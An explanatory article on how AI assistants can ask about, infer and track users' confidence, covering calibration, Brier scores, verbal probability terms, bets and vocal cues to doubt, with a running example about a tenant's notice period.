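# Assistants that ask about and track how sure their users are

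## What it means for an assistant to know how sure its user is

An AI assistant can take account of how sure its user is, as well as what the user believes or wants. A user's confidence is how likely they think it is that a belief or choice of theirs is right. The assistant can ask about this confidence or infer it from what the user says and does. It can then keep the result in a user model and adjust its help accordingly. A user model is whatever a system stores or computes about a user's knowledge, beliefs, confidence or wishes. Most of these concepts are older than AI assistants and come from weather forecasting, library reference desks and the philosophy of probability.

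Suppose a tenant writes to an assistant, "I think I have to give 60 days' notice if I leave my flat early. What should I do?" She is about 70% sure of the 60 days and half remembers that it might be 30. Her "I think" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, and it gives only a rough idea of how sure she is. She also doesn't know whether she wants to move at all, but she leaves that out of her message.

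### What the tenant is unsure about

Her doubt about the notice period concerns a fact that her lease settles, so an assistant can help by finding the clause or telling her where to look. Asking her to think harder would probably leave her 70% sure.

The tenant can't find out from a document whether she wants to move, because that depends on her own preferences. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this difference between preferences and facts to design AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking database. At each step, their system chooses between acting, asking the user and checking the world, because only the user can clarify an unstated preference, while facts should come from tools and records. Their model deals with the agent's own uncertainty about what to do next, but the division also applies to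 users' doubts as long as the user has a settled goal. Li and colleagues assume that the user has a goal and hasn't spelled it out. But if the assistant asks the tenant whether she wants to move, her honest answer is "I don't know", so asking doesn't resolve her doubt.

Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, note that people can be unsure of their goals even when they come to a system with a task. Health researchers call the tenant's state decisional conflict, meaning uncertainty about which course of action to take, and usually measure it with a questionnaire. Information such as what leaving would cost and what she would be giving up helps her decide. She may well form her preference during the conversation, in which case the assistant has influenced it.

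She may also be unsure what she is asking for. "What should I do?" could be a request for the notice rules, the cheapest way out of the lease, or help in deciding. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, considered this normal for people who use a search system. They argued that it is unrealistic to ask people to say exactly what they need to know, because they are searching for the very knowledge they lack. They complained that systems which look for the document most like the query cannot use the doubt that prompted the search.

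Librarians had already been dealing with this problem. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed librarians in specialist libraries and described four levels of a question. The first is a need that the person cannot yet put into words. The second is a conscious but rambling description, the third is a formal statement, and the fourth is the question as the person puts it to the system, cut to fit what they expect the system to hold. A skilled librarian works back from that question toward the original need. One librarian recalled a man who wanted something on "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals, then soldered ones, and after a few exchanges the man was able to say that he meant the wrapped type. The wrong guesses helped because he could reject them more easily than he could describe what he wanted. An assistant could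 help the tenant in the same way by offering her two readings of her question.

These doubts also depend on one another, which makes it hard to fix an order for dealing with them. Li and colleagues have their system settle what the user wants before it checks facts, because the goal can determine which facts matter. A tenant who wants to sublet needs a different clause from one who wants to end the lease. But when a tenant is undecided, the facts can determine the goal. Whether she leaves early may depend on whether it costs one month's rent or four, so the assistant does better to find out the cost before settling what she wants.

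### Felt, stated and perceived confidence

An assistant has no direct access to its user's felt confidence, which is how sure she privately is. Her stated confidence is how sure she says she is when asked. Her perceived confidence is how sure she seems to a listener or a system, judging by her wording, her voice or how long she takes to answer.

People have ordinary reasons to express more or less confidence than they feel. Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020), in *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, give the examples of a politician who doubts a policy but defends it with great confidence to win over voters, and an employee who is certain that his manager is wrong but says so tentatively to avoid friction. A tenant writing to a chatbot on her letting agent's website might sound surer of her rights than she is. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty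 in Speech*, separate stated from perceived confidence. They call it "nearly impossible" to measure the internal level and use speakers' own ratings as a proxy.

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey proposed that the strength of a belief lies in how far a person would act on it. He argued that it cannot be the strength of a feeling, because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with practically no feeling at all. His argument gives a reason to doubt that users can tell how sure they are by consulting a feeling that the assistant cannot observe.

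His example is a traveller at a crossroads who rather thinks that one of the two roads is right, and who sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the shorter the detour he will make. Write *r* for the value of arriving at the right place, *w* for the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f(d)* for the cost of a detour of length *d*. If he asks, and the answer is reliable, he ends up with *r − f(d)*. If he does not ask, he can expect *pr + (1 − p)w*, where *p* is his degree of belief that he is on the right road. At the longest detour he would accept, the two amounts are equal, and so

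*p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)*.

The tenant's case works the same way. Suppose her rent is 1,200 dollars a month, and giving 60 days' notice when 30 would have been enough means paying an unnecessary month's rent. If she would spend at most 360 dollars' worth of time and fees to have someone check the lease, her degree of belief that it requires 60 days is 1 − 360/1,200, or 0.7.

This gives private confidence a definite meaning without relying on feelings, but an assistant still can't observe it directly. It depends on what a user would do in situations that mostly never arise, and an assistant sees only a few of the things she actually does. Ramsey also warned that offering someone a bet, the traditional way of measuring belief, may change the person's opinion. A question may do the same, since a tenant who had not thought much about the 60 days may begin to wonder about them once an assistant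 asks how sure she is. An assistant therefore always has to work from what a user says or does, which depends on her manners and how she uses words like "probably" as well as on what she believes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Even if the assistant knew that its user was exactly 70% sure of a claim, it would still have to decide how much to rely on that figure. That depends on the user's calibration, which is how well her confidence matches her accuracy. If a well-calibrated person is 70% sure of each of 100 claims, about 70 of them are true.

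Suppose a user answers ten questions about her lease, says she is 70% sure of each answer, and gets seven right. She is calibrated, at least on this small sample. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Each right answer adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each wrong one adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. Lower scores are better. If she had said 90% every time, the same answers would have given her a score of 0.25.

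Two equally well calibrated users can differ in how useful their stated confidence is to an assistant. Suppose a neighbour also gets seven of the ten right, but says he is 100% sure of four answers, all correct, and 50% sure of the other six, three of which are correct. He is exactly as well calibrated as the tenant and scores 0.15, but his figures are more useful because they show which six answers to check. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) makes the same point about rain. It argues that forecasts need to do more than match the observed frequencies, and that the most useful ones are generally near 0% or 100%.

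Brier was looking for a score that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they thought. It is easy to see why his works. If a person's real confidence is *q* and she states *s*, the score she should expect is *q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²*, which comes to *q(1 − q) + (s − q)²*. She can do nothing about the first term. The second is zero only when she states what she believes, so bluster and false modesty both cost her. (His original version adds up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, runs from 0 to 2, and gives values twice as large as the ones above.)

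Sicilia and Alikhani use the same arithmetic to compare a person's stated probability with the true one. Suppose the tenant says there is a 70% chance that her landlord will find a replacement within a month, and the real chance is 40%. Her expected score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The 0.24 comes from chance in whether the landlord finds someone, and only the 0.09 comes from her own error. They call the gap between the two probabilities her "false uncertainty". It is +0.3 here, and it is positive when she is overconfident and negative when she is underconfident. The question about the lease clause doesn't involve chance, so the true probability is 1 or 0, and an answer of 70% is either 0.3 too low or 0.7 too high.

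None of this helps with whether she wants to move. "I'm 60% sure I want to leave" has no outcome to score it against, except perhaps later regret, which depends on much besides how well she knew what she wanted. An assistant also can't judge anyone's calibration from a single claim. It needs a record of many claims by the same person and how they turned out.

### Sure or unsure, right or wrong

For a single factual claim a coarser scheme is often enough:

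| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | Knowledge | Misconception |
| **Unsure** | Lucky guess or lack of confidence | Known ignorance |

The scheme comes from teaching. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) combined multiple-choice answers with certainty ratings to identify misconceptions. Pon-Barry and Shieber argue that learners are most seriously stuck when their confidence doesn't match their correctness.

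Each cell calls for different help. If the tenant is sure of the 60 days and right, the assistant can draft the notice. If she is sure and wrong, she won't think to ask, so the assistant has to raise it and show her the clause. If she is unsure and wrong, a plain answer will do, since she already knows she needs one. Being unsure and right is harder to interpret, and Pon-Barry and Shieber suggest a follow-up question. Asking "What makes you think it's 60?" would distinguish a tenant who remembers reading the clause, and lacks only confidence, from one who picked 60 because a friend's lease has it.

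An assistant can fill in the columns of this table only if it has the right answer. Without the lease, it can at best tell whether the tenant is sure, not whether she knows the answer or has a misconception. The rows are also less clear-cut than they look. Whether 70% counts as "sure" depends on the consequences of being wrong, so it may be plenty for deciding which drawer to search for the lease but rather low for sending a notice that could waste a month's rent. Political Science Now's *Measuring Misperceptions?* reports that people who say they are 100% certain of a falsehood often answer differently later, so "misconception" can suggest a firmer belief than they hold.

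### From a signal to a reply

To use any of this, an assistant has to obtain a signal, turn it into an estimate, store the estimate and act on it. It can make a mistake at any step. Suppose the tenant adds, "I'm really not sure about this." She means the move, but the assistant thinks she means the notice period, so it lowers its estimate of how sure she is about that and stores the result. The next day she finds the lease and reads the clause but doesn't tell the assistant, which keeps explaining notice periods when she no longer needs it to.

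That mistake is merely tiresome, but overestimating her confidence can leave her worse off than if the assistant had made no estimate. Suppose one assistant makes no estimate and tells every tenant to check the lease before giving notice, which costs her 50 dollars' worth of time. A second assistant takes her brisk tone to mean that she is 97% sure, and leaves out the reminder. If she is well calibrated and really is that sure, the expected loss from not checking is 3% of 1,200 dollars, or 36 dollars, so leaving out the reminder saves her 14 dollars. If she is only 70% sure, the expected loss is 360 dollars, which is 310 dollars more than the check would have cost.

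On these invented figures, if the second assistant misjudges one tenant who is not sure, the harm cancels the benefit of being right about some 22 who are. That number would be lower if less were at stake, or if checking were more trouble. But the tenant would have trouble catching the error herself, because all she sees is a helpful reply with no reminder in it.

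## Asking users how sure they are

The most direct way to learn how sure the tenant is about her 60 days' notice is to ask her. She can answer with a percentage, a point on a scale, a word, a range or a bet, or say she doesn't know. Each kind of answer gives different information and is prone to different errors.

### Percentages and rating scales

An assistant can use a percentage directly in a calculation. In the earlier example, checking the lease costs the tenant 50 dollars and an unnecessary month's rent costs her 1,200, so checking is worthwhile unless she is more than about 96% sure (1 − 50/1,200).

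Few people report numbers that finely. Kucharski (2026), in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which over 5,000 people put percentages on 19 phrases such as "likely". More than half of the estimates were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in a five, and one person in five rounded every answer. A tenant with the same habit will say either 95% or 100%, which are on opposite sides of the 96% line, although she may hardly feel a difference between them. Her figure may also be wrong even if she picks it carefully. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities are poorly calibrated and tend toward overconfidence.

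Choosing a point on a rating scale takes a user less effort than giving a percentage. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) used a seven-point scale from "Not confident at all" to "Very confident". But a 5 has no fixed meaning, so an assistant can't compare it with 96%, or calculate a Brier score for it, until it has found out how often this user is right when she says 5.

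A crude scale can show who is likely to defer to an AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looks at 206 cases in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence at the lowest of five points, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at the highest. The difference is large, although the analysis was exploratory and the group was small.

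### What people mean by "likely"

Words come more naturally than numbers and don't imply more precision than the speaker has. Their average meanings look fairly orderly. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies and puts "very likely" at about 85%, "quite likely" at 72%, "probable" at 68% and "somewhat likely" at 59%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, gives almost the same average for "very likely", 84%.

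But an assistant talks to one person at a time, and individuals differ widely from these averages. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche forecasts in Scotland, members of the public took "likely" to mean anything from under 10% to 100%. Forecasters also disagreed. Ten of 19 took it to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some of these figures may be low because avalanches are rare, so even a 10% chance of setting one off counts as high. If so, the same forecaster might mean something quite different by "likely" when talking about rain.

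Publishing official definitions of words like "unlikely" helps surprisingly little. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, people's answers overlapped with the official range by an average of 32%. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, made no substantial difference. Printing the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the overlap to 66%. An assistant that offers its user a choice of words should therefore print the range on each button. The study tested how people interpret these words, not how they use them to describe their own beliefs, but users choosing from a menu also have to interpret the options.

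An assistant could instead learn what each user means by each word, but this works only if each person uses a word consistently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews conclude that people do use a word in much the same way from one occasion to the next, while other studies find that what a person means by it changes with context.

A language model adds an error of its own when it turns the user's word into a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models translated such words much as people do, but with a much stronger bias toward what they already believed about the statement. A model may therefore underestimate a user's confidence when the two disagree. If the tenant writes that her notice period is "probably 60 days" and the model expects 30, it may read her "probably" as weaker than she meant.

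### Ranges and "I don't know"

Two tenants can both say they are 70% sure but differ in how firmly they hold that estimate. One has read the lease and half remembers the clause, while the other is going by what leases usually say. Asking for a range shows the difference, because the first might say "65 to 75%" and the second "40 to 90%". The second tenant is likely to change their estimate more after learning something new.

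Asking for ranges adds work and confusion. Wintle and colleagues asked for a lowest, a best and a highest estimate, and some people gave them in an impossible order. The researchers had to change 184 lowest values, 137 highest values and 116 best estimates. A range of probabilities is also hard to score, since finding "60 days" in a lease doesn't show whether "40 to 90%" was a good answer. Ranges for quantities are easier to judge. If a user gives many ranges that she is 90% sure of, such as "between 30 and 60 days", about nine in ten should contain the true figure.

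An explicit "I don't know" option distinguishes users who have no idea from users who have evidence pointing both ways. Without it, both are likely to settle on 50%, and the assistant can't tell whether to explain the rule from the beginning or help with a conflict between two things the user has read. But "I don't know" is also the easiest answer to give, so people who know something useful can choose it to avoid thinking. The tenant who says "I don't know" may still be able to say that it is one month or two. A follow-up such as "If you had to guess?" recovers this information but adds a second question.

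### Bets and scoring rules

A bet makes the user risk something on how sure she says she is. This comes close to Ramsey's view of belief as readiness to act. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried bets with people who were guessing whether strangers earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each player had 200 coins, worth one dollar in total, and could stake up to ten on a guess. Players won the amount staked if they were right and lost it if they were wrong.

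These bets are a poor measure of confidence. A player who is 70% sure and stakes *b* coins can expect to gain *0.7b − 0.3b = 0.4b*, so she does best by staking all ten. At 55% the expected gain is only *0.1b*, but ten coins is still the best stake. Anyone who only wants the most coins should therefore stake the maximum whenever they are more than 50% sure, so their bets are the same at 55% as at 95%. Players who stake less may be doubtful, or they may just dislike losing.

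A proper scoring rule avoids this by setting rewards or penalties so that people do best, on average, when they report exactly what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. It is a penalty, and a person's expected penalty rises by the square of the gap between her report and her belief. If the tenant believes a claim at 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 when she reports 0.7 and 0.21 + (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.25 when she reports 0.9. Exaggerating therefore raises her expected penalty by 0.04, as does reporting 0.5 out of modesty.

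Squaring the distance between a user's reported confidence and the outcome gives her the lowest expected penalty when she reports how sure she is. If the penalty were the distance itself, a user who is 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so the rule would encourage her to overstate her confidence.

In practice, the incentive to answer honestly is weak. If an assistant paid a user 100 coins minus 100 times her Brier score and she was 70% sure of her answer, reporting 70% would earn her 79 coins on average, while reporting 90% would earn her 75. An error of ten percentage points would cost her only one coin on average. A user who wants to seem knowledgeable may accept these losses. The rule also requires someone to find out the right answer, and it assumes that users care about their average score rather than avoiding one terrible result.

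### Correcting a report from the user's record

An assistant can also leave the user's reports as they are and adjust how it reads them. Suppose it has found that claims the tenant puts at 90% prove right 70% of the time. The next time she says 90%, it can use 70% instead. This lowers its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, the same 0.04 reduction as before. The adjustment doesn't help the assistant tell her right claims from her wrong ones, because every claim she puts at 90% now counts as 70%.

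How many claims this takes depends on whether the assistant needs to detect her overconfidence or to measure it. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten claims at 90% will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so seven out of ten is only a hint. With 14 or fewer out of 20, the figure falls to about 1%. Twenty claims are therefore enough to suspect that something is wrong, but they leave her true rate very uncertain:

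| Claims stated at 90% | Number right | Plausible true rate (95% interval) | Cautious reading of the next "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40–89% | 83% |
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% | 80% |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% | 73% |
| 320 | 224 | 65–75% | 71% |

The estimate in the last column starts at her stated 90% and moves gradually toward her actual record. It adds her real claims to 20 imaginary ones made at 90%, 18 of them right. After ten real claims, seven of them right, that gives (18 + 7)/(20 + 10), or 83%. The choice of 20 is a judgement. An assistant with many users could instead start from how often other people's 90% claims turn out to be true.

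Few users will ever make 320 checkable claims at 90% confidence alone. The assistant needs fewer claims at each level if it assumes that a user's overconfidence follows one pattern. A common choice is to shrink the logarithm of the odds by the same factor at every level. The factor that turns 90% into 70% is about 0.39, and it turns 80% into 63% and 99% into 85%. Every checkable claim she makes then helps to estimate that one factor, but if she is overconfident about law and underconfident about cooking, the factor will be wrong for both.

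Her record is also unlikely to be a fair sample. An assistant learns how a claim turned out mostly when she reports back, and she may do that more often when something has gone wrong. People's self-knowledge also may not be steady enough for an assistant to learn. Rahnev (2024) assessed many measures of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and found that a person's results on one occasion often did not predict their results on the next very well.

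### Teaching users to judge their own confidence

Ma and colleagues instead tried to improve the confidence itself. In each of their three studies, people judged from eight facts, such as age, occupation and working hours, whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and gave their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. The researchers measured the expected calibration error, for which lower is better. They sorted the answers into bands of similar confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

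In the first study, the researchers did not try to change the confidence of the 94 participants, who answered on their own, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Participants with larger calibration errors more often ended up wrong, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their calibration or accuracy.

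In the second study, Ma and colleagues removed the AI and tested 241 people, comparing three remedies with no remedy. One group, before rating their confidence, had to say which facts pointed against their answer and why it might be wrong. Another group placed the bets described above. The third group started with 20 practice cases, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident. They then saw a summary of their record.

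All three groups were more accurate than the control group. Calibration improved with opposing reasons and with feedback, but not significantly with bets. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins may not have been worth enough. Another possible explanation is that the bets gave no reward for telling 60% from 90%. People found giving opposing reasons more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods, and they tended to like it less. Bets and feedback did not have these drawbacks. The control group had the worst calibration but rated its confidence as more appropriate than the opposing-reasons and feedback groups rated theirs, so users' opinions of their own calibration are not very reliable.

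The third study used the AI again. Of 117 people, 57 had the feedback session and 60 did not. The trained group was better calibrated and more accurate, both before and after seeing the AI's suggestions. Before seeing them, the trained group got 78% right, compared with 75% for the AI alone. When person and AI disagreed, members of the trained group more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. They rejected good advice less often than the untrained group, but accepted bad advice about as often. Siding with the more confident of the two also led them to make more errors than the untrained group when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

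It is hard to say how much of this came from better calibration, because the feedback group had practised on 20 cases with the answers supplied and may have just learned the task. When overconfident people become more accurate, their calibration error shrinks even if their confidence stays the same. Ma and colleagues also used a stricter test that counted only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and the trained group did not do significantly better on it. The study is good evidence for practice with feedback, but weaker evidence that calibration by itself makes people better at using advice.

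Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) studied the idea in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* with 121 people who predicted share prices. When participants disagreed with the AI, they accepted its prediction 23% of the time if they were confident and 42% of the time if they were not. The paper estimates a possible gain in team performance of nearly 50%, but this is an upper bound that assumes a system could set people's confidence at will. The researchers did not test a way to do this.

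### Before or after the assistant's answer

To learn how confident users are on their own, an assistant has to ask before it answers. Colombatto and colleagues had 300 people plan events such as a camping trip, and gave some of them, chosen at random, advice from a language model. Those who received the advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from the advice, and people who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the gap. Confidence reported after an answer thus includes any reassurance the answer gave. It can help predict whether the tenant is about to send her notice, but it is a poor guide to what she knew to begin with.

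Asking users how sure they are before answering also shows which users a wrong answer could mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who never learned whether the models' advice had been right kept following it. By the final trials, the models reversed people's beliefs 89% of the time in an experiment where participants started out unsure, compared with 44% in one where they started out confident.

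Over a longer session, an assistant can influence the confidence users report even if it asks before giving each answer. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. In the middle stage, people gave their own confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer, but it still drifted toward the AI's average confidence of about 80%. In the last stage, it remained closer to that figure than it had been at the start. Their accuracy did not change. Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the drift. If an assistant has sounded confident throughout a long session, the confidence the tenant reports may therefore partly reflect the assistant's.

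### What a question does to the person asked

Ramsey worried that offering a bet might change the opinion it was meant to measure. Psychologists call such effects reactivity. Findings on whether confidence questions cause it conflict, and timing seems to explain some of the conflict. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, flashed two patches of dots on a screen and asked people which had more. People who answered first and then rated their confidence were right 79.8% of the time, about the same as people who gave no rating (79.2%). Accuracy fell to 71.3% when people had to give both at once by choosing between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". Judging dots is very different from reading a lease, but an assistant can easily take the precaution of letting the tenant say "60 days" before asking how sure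 she is.

The wording may matter too. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), Double and Birney gave people reasoning puzzles and asked a rating question after each one. The question made no difference to scores on average. But in one experiment, people who had expected to do well scored higher when the question contained the word "confident", even if it only asked about whether two coloured squares matched. In a second experiment, people who had expected to do badly scored lower when asked how confident they were in their answers. Asking "How likely is it" that the answer was correct showed no such effect, although the two wordings did not differ significantly. Ratings from the "how likely" question also followed accuracy less closely (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.68 for "confident"), so an assistant that avoids the word "confident" to spare a nervous user may get a less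 useful answer.

These experiments measured performance, and there is less evidence about confidence itself. *Think twice* reports two online experiments in which people rated their confidence and then immediately rated it again. The second rating separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first. However, *Reactivity to Confidence Ratings During Reasoning and Problem Solving*, a doctoral thesis, finds that asking people for confidence ratings made them worse at monitoring themselves.

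Repeated questions also take time and patience. In one older experiment that Double and Birney cite, rating confidence after every decision made the decisions themselves 23 to 24% slower. An assistant can save users most of this effort by asking only when the answer would change its reply, and by asking for no more precision than it needs. It can ask the tenant, "Are you sure enough to send the notice without checking the lease?" instead of asking for a percentage.

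Being asked questions may also make users less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant for everyday choices such as finding a flat. It first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those people then spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing its answer, against 81 seconds for the others, and were more confident about using it unchanged. They accepted 52% of the answers that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% in the other group. Since the questions also led to more personal answers, the experiment doesn't show how much of this the asking alone caused. But people who had been asked accepted errors more often in the parts of the answer that the questions had touched on (60%, against 43% elsewhere), even though every answer respected the preferences they had given. A question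 about confidence might instead make the tenant more careful, by reminding her that she could be wrong. It might also make her feel that the assistant has already taken her doubts into account, giving her less reason to open the lease.

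## Reading doubt from voice, wording and timing

Asking the tenant how sure she is takes up her time and may change her answer. An assistant can avoid both problems by estimating her confidence from signals she gives anyway, such as a pause, a rising tone or an "I think". People do this in conversation, and psychologists have measured how accurately.

### What listeners hear

Smith and Clark (1993), in *On the Course of Answering Questions*, asked people factual questions, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. The participants then rated how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer in a list (their "feeling of knowing") and took a multiple-choice test. The unsure speakers took longer to answer, used fillers such as "uh", ended on a rising tone and added hedges such as "I guess", according to the summary by Krahmer and Swerts (2005) in *How children and adults produce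 and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*.

In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played people recorded replies and asked them to rate their "feeling of another's knowing", or their impression of whether the speaker knew the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long pause or ended on a rising tone. To check that the pause itself mattered, Brennan and Williams edited recordings so that replies came after either one second or five. The longer pause lowered the ratings of answers, and a pause containing "um" or "uh" lowered them more than a silent one.

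When the reply was "I don't know", pauses and fillers had the opposite effect. Listeners who heard a long wait before it thought the speaker more likely to know the answer. This makes sense because someone who knows the answer but can't quite recall it will search for it before replying, which someone with no idea doesn't need to do. If the tenant says "Um... I don't know", a follow-up such as "One month or two?" is therefore more likely to be worth asking.

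Krahmer and Swerts filmed 20 adults answering 40 questions each and compared their feeling of knowing, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with and without each signal:

| Signal | Answers: present | Answers: absent | "I don't know": present | "I don't know": absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| High tone at the end | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
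| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Grimace or other "funny face" | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

All the differences are statistically reliable for answers, but only the differences for fillers and delays are reliable for "I don't know". Even delayed answers had an average rating of 0.75, so a pause suggests that a speaker is less sure than usual, not that she is guessing.

Other adults then watched some of the clips and rated how certain the speakers were, giving confident speakers an average of 0.79 and doubtful ones 0.32. The clips came from the top and bottom of each speaker's ratings, so they were easier to judge than ordinary conversation. Seven- and eight-year-olds were harder to read (0.70 against 0.44), and their fillers had little to do with how sure they were. An assistant for children therefore can't simply reuse what works for adults.

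### When people sound surer than they are

Pon-Barry and Shieber collected ratings of how certain speakers felt and how certain they sounded in the same recordings. Twenty speakers each completed 30 sentences aloud by choosing from a list of words, which gave 600 recordings. Ten sentences were about public transport in Boston, and the other 20 called for a vocabulary word, with options as obscure as "spoffish". A beep told the speakers to start reading 1.5 seconds after the options appeared, so they had to choose quickly. They rated their own certainty from 1 to 5 after each recording, and five listeners, who knew neither the transport questions nor the options, rated how certain they sounded.

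The speakers' and listeners' ratings had a correlation of only 0.42, so each accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. The speakers gave themselves an average of 2.6, and the listeners gave them 3.5. The listeners' average was more than one point above the speaker's own rating in 41% of the recordings and more than one point below it in only 8%. Some speakers sounded confident even when they felt unsure, while others spoke meekly when they felt certain.

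An assistant that heard what these listeners heard would err mostly by overestimating confidence, which is the worse mistake in the tenant's case. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though, because the speakers were reading fixed sentences. They couldn't add an "I think" or rephrase, so the listeners had fewer cues than they would in a conversation.

### What a classifier learns to detect

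A classifier trained on listeners' labels learns how sure people sound and reproduces the listeners' mistakes. Pon-Barry and Shieber trained some models on listeners' ratings and others on speakers' own ratings, using measurements of pitch, loudness and timing.

In *Detecting Certainness in Spoken Tutorial Dialogues*, Liscombe, Hirschberg and Venditti (2005) relied only on perceived confidence. They used recordings of 17 students discussing physics problems with a human tutor, which other researchers had collected to develop a tutoring system. One person labelled the students' 6,778 turns as certain, uncertain, neutral or mixed, and Liscombe and colleagues left out the mixed ones.

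| Study | Target | Information used | Accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pon-Barry and Shieber | Stated confidence, two levels | Voice | 66% | 52% |
| Pon-Barry and Shieber | Stated confidence, two levels | Voice, listeners' ratings and whether the answer was right | 75% | 52% |
| Pon-Barry and Shieber | Perceived confidence, three levels | Voice over the whole sentence | 69% | 56% |
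| Pon-Barry and Shieber | Perceived confidence, three levels | The same, plus voice around the doubtful phrase | 75% | 56% |
| Liscombe and colleagues | Perceived confidence, three levels | Voice | 76% | 66% |

For stated confidence, most of the rise from 66% to 75% came from knowing whether the answer was right. Pon-Barry and Shieber could reach 72% without any sound by assuming that speakers felt sure when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. An assistant that has the tenant's lease could use the same rule, but the rule would miss every user who is sure and wrong.

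The 76% that Liscombe and colleagues report may be too high for an assistant meeting a new user. They divided the turns at random, so the same students appeared in both the training and test data, as Pon-Barry and Shieber point out. The labels were also partly subjective. Three people who labelled the same 505 turns reached moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

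The labeller also marked only about 14% of the turns as uncertain, which makes false alarms a problem. If a detector caught 80% of the uncertain turns and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, then of every 1,000 turns it would correctly flag about 109 and wrongly flag about 173. More than six in ten of its alarms would be false, so an assistant that offered reassurance after each one would mostly be reassuring people who didn't need it.

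Detecting doubt also doesn't reveal what the speaker is unsure about. Pon-Barry and Shieber tested whether models could identify which of two phrases caused the doubt in each of 43 doubtful-sounding sentences. The best model was correct in 39 cases, compared with 29 for a model without voice measurements. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the models only had to choose between two candidates.

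### Confidence and accuracy in the voice

The speakers in these studies had a listener, so they may have signalled doubt on purpose. A wrong answer is less embarrassing if the speaker sounded unsure. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, tested forty people with no listener present. A made-up word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds. The participants chose the word from two options, said it aloud and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

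Doubt was still audible in the 9,033 usable answers. Pitch tended to rise and then fall in confident answers, and to fall and then rise in doubtful ones. Loudness varied with whether the speaker was right, but had no clear link with confidence after controlling for accuracy. Pitch reflected both accuracy and confidence early in the word, but only confidence toward the end.

Goupil and Aucouturier then trained classifiers to detect confidence and accuracy separately. The classifiers scored about 56% for confidence, where guessing would give about 50%, and 55% for accuracy, rising to 60% when speakers said they were fully confident. The last figure suggests that a voice can contain traces of a mistake that the speaker hasn't noticed. An assistant could in principle use these traces to find a user who is sure but wrong. But 60% is too close to guessing to justify interrupting anyone, and the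 researchers got it from single words in a laboratory, after adjusting for each speaker's usual voice.

Speech rate was a less reliable cue. Earlier studies had found that confident people talk faster, but in this study they said each word more slowly. Goupil and Aucouturier suggest that the time pressure of their task may explain the difference. If so, an assistant that learns this cue from relaxed conversation could confuse confidence with doubt when the user is in a hurry.

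### Hedges

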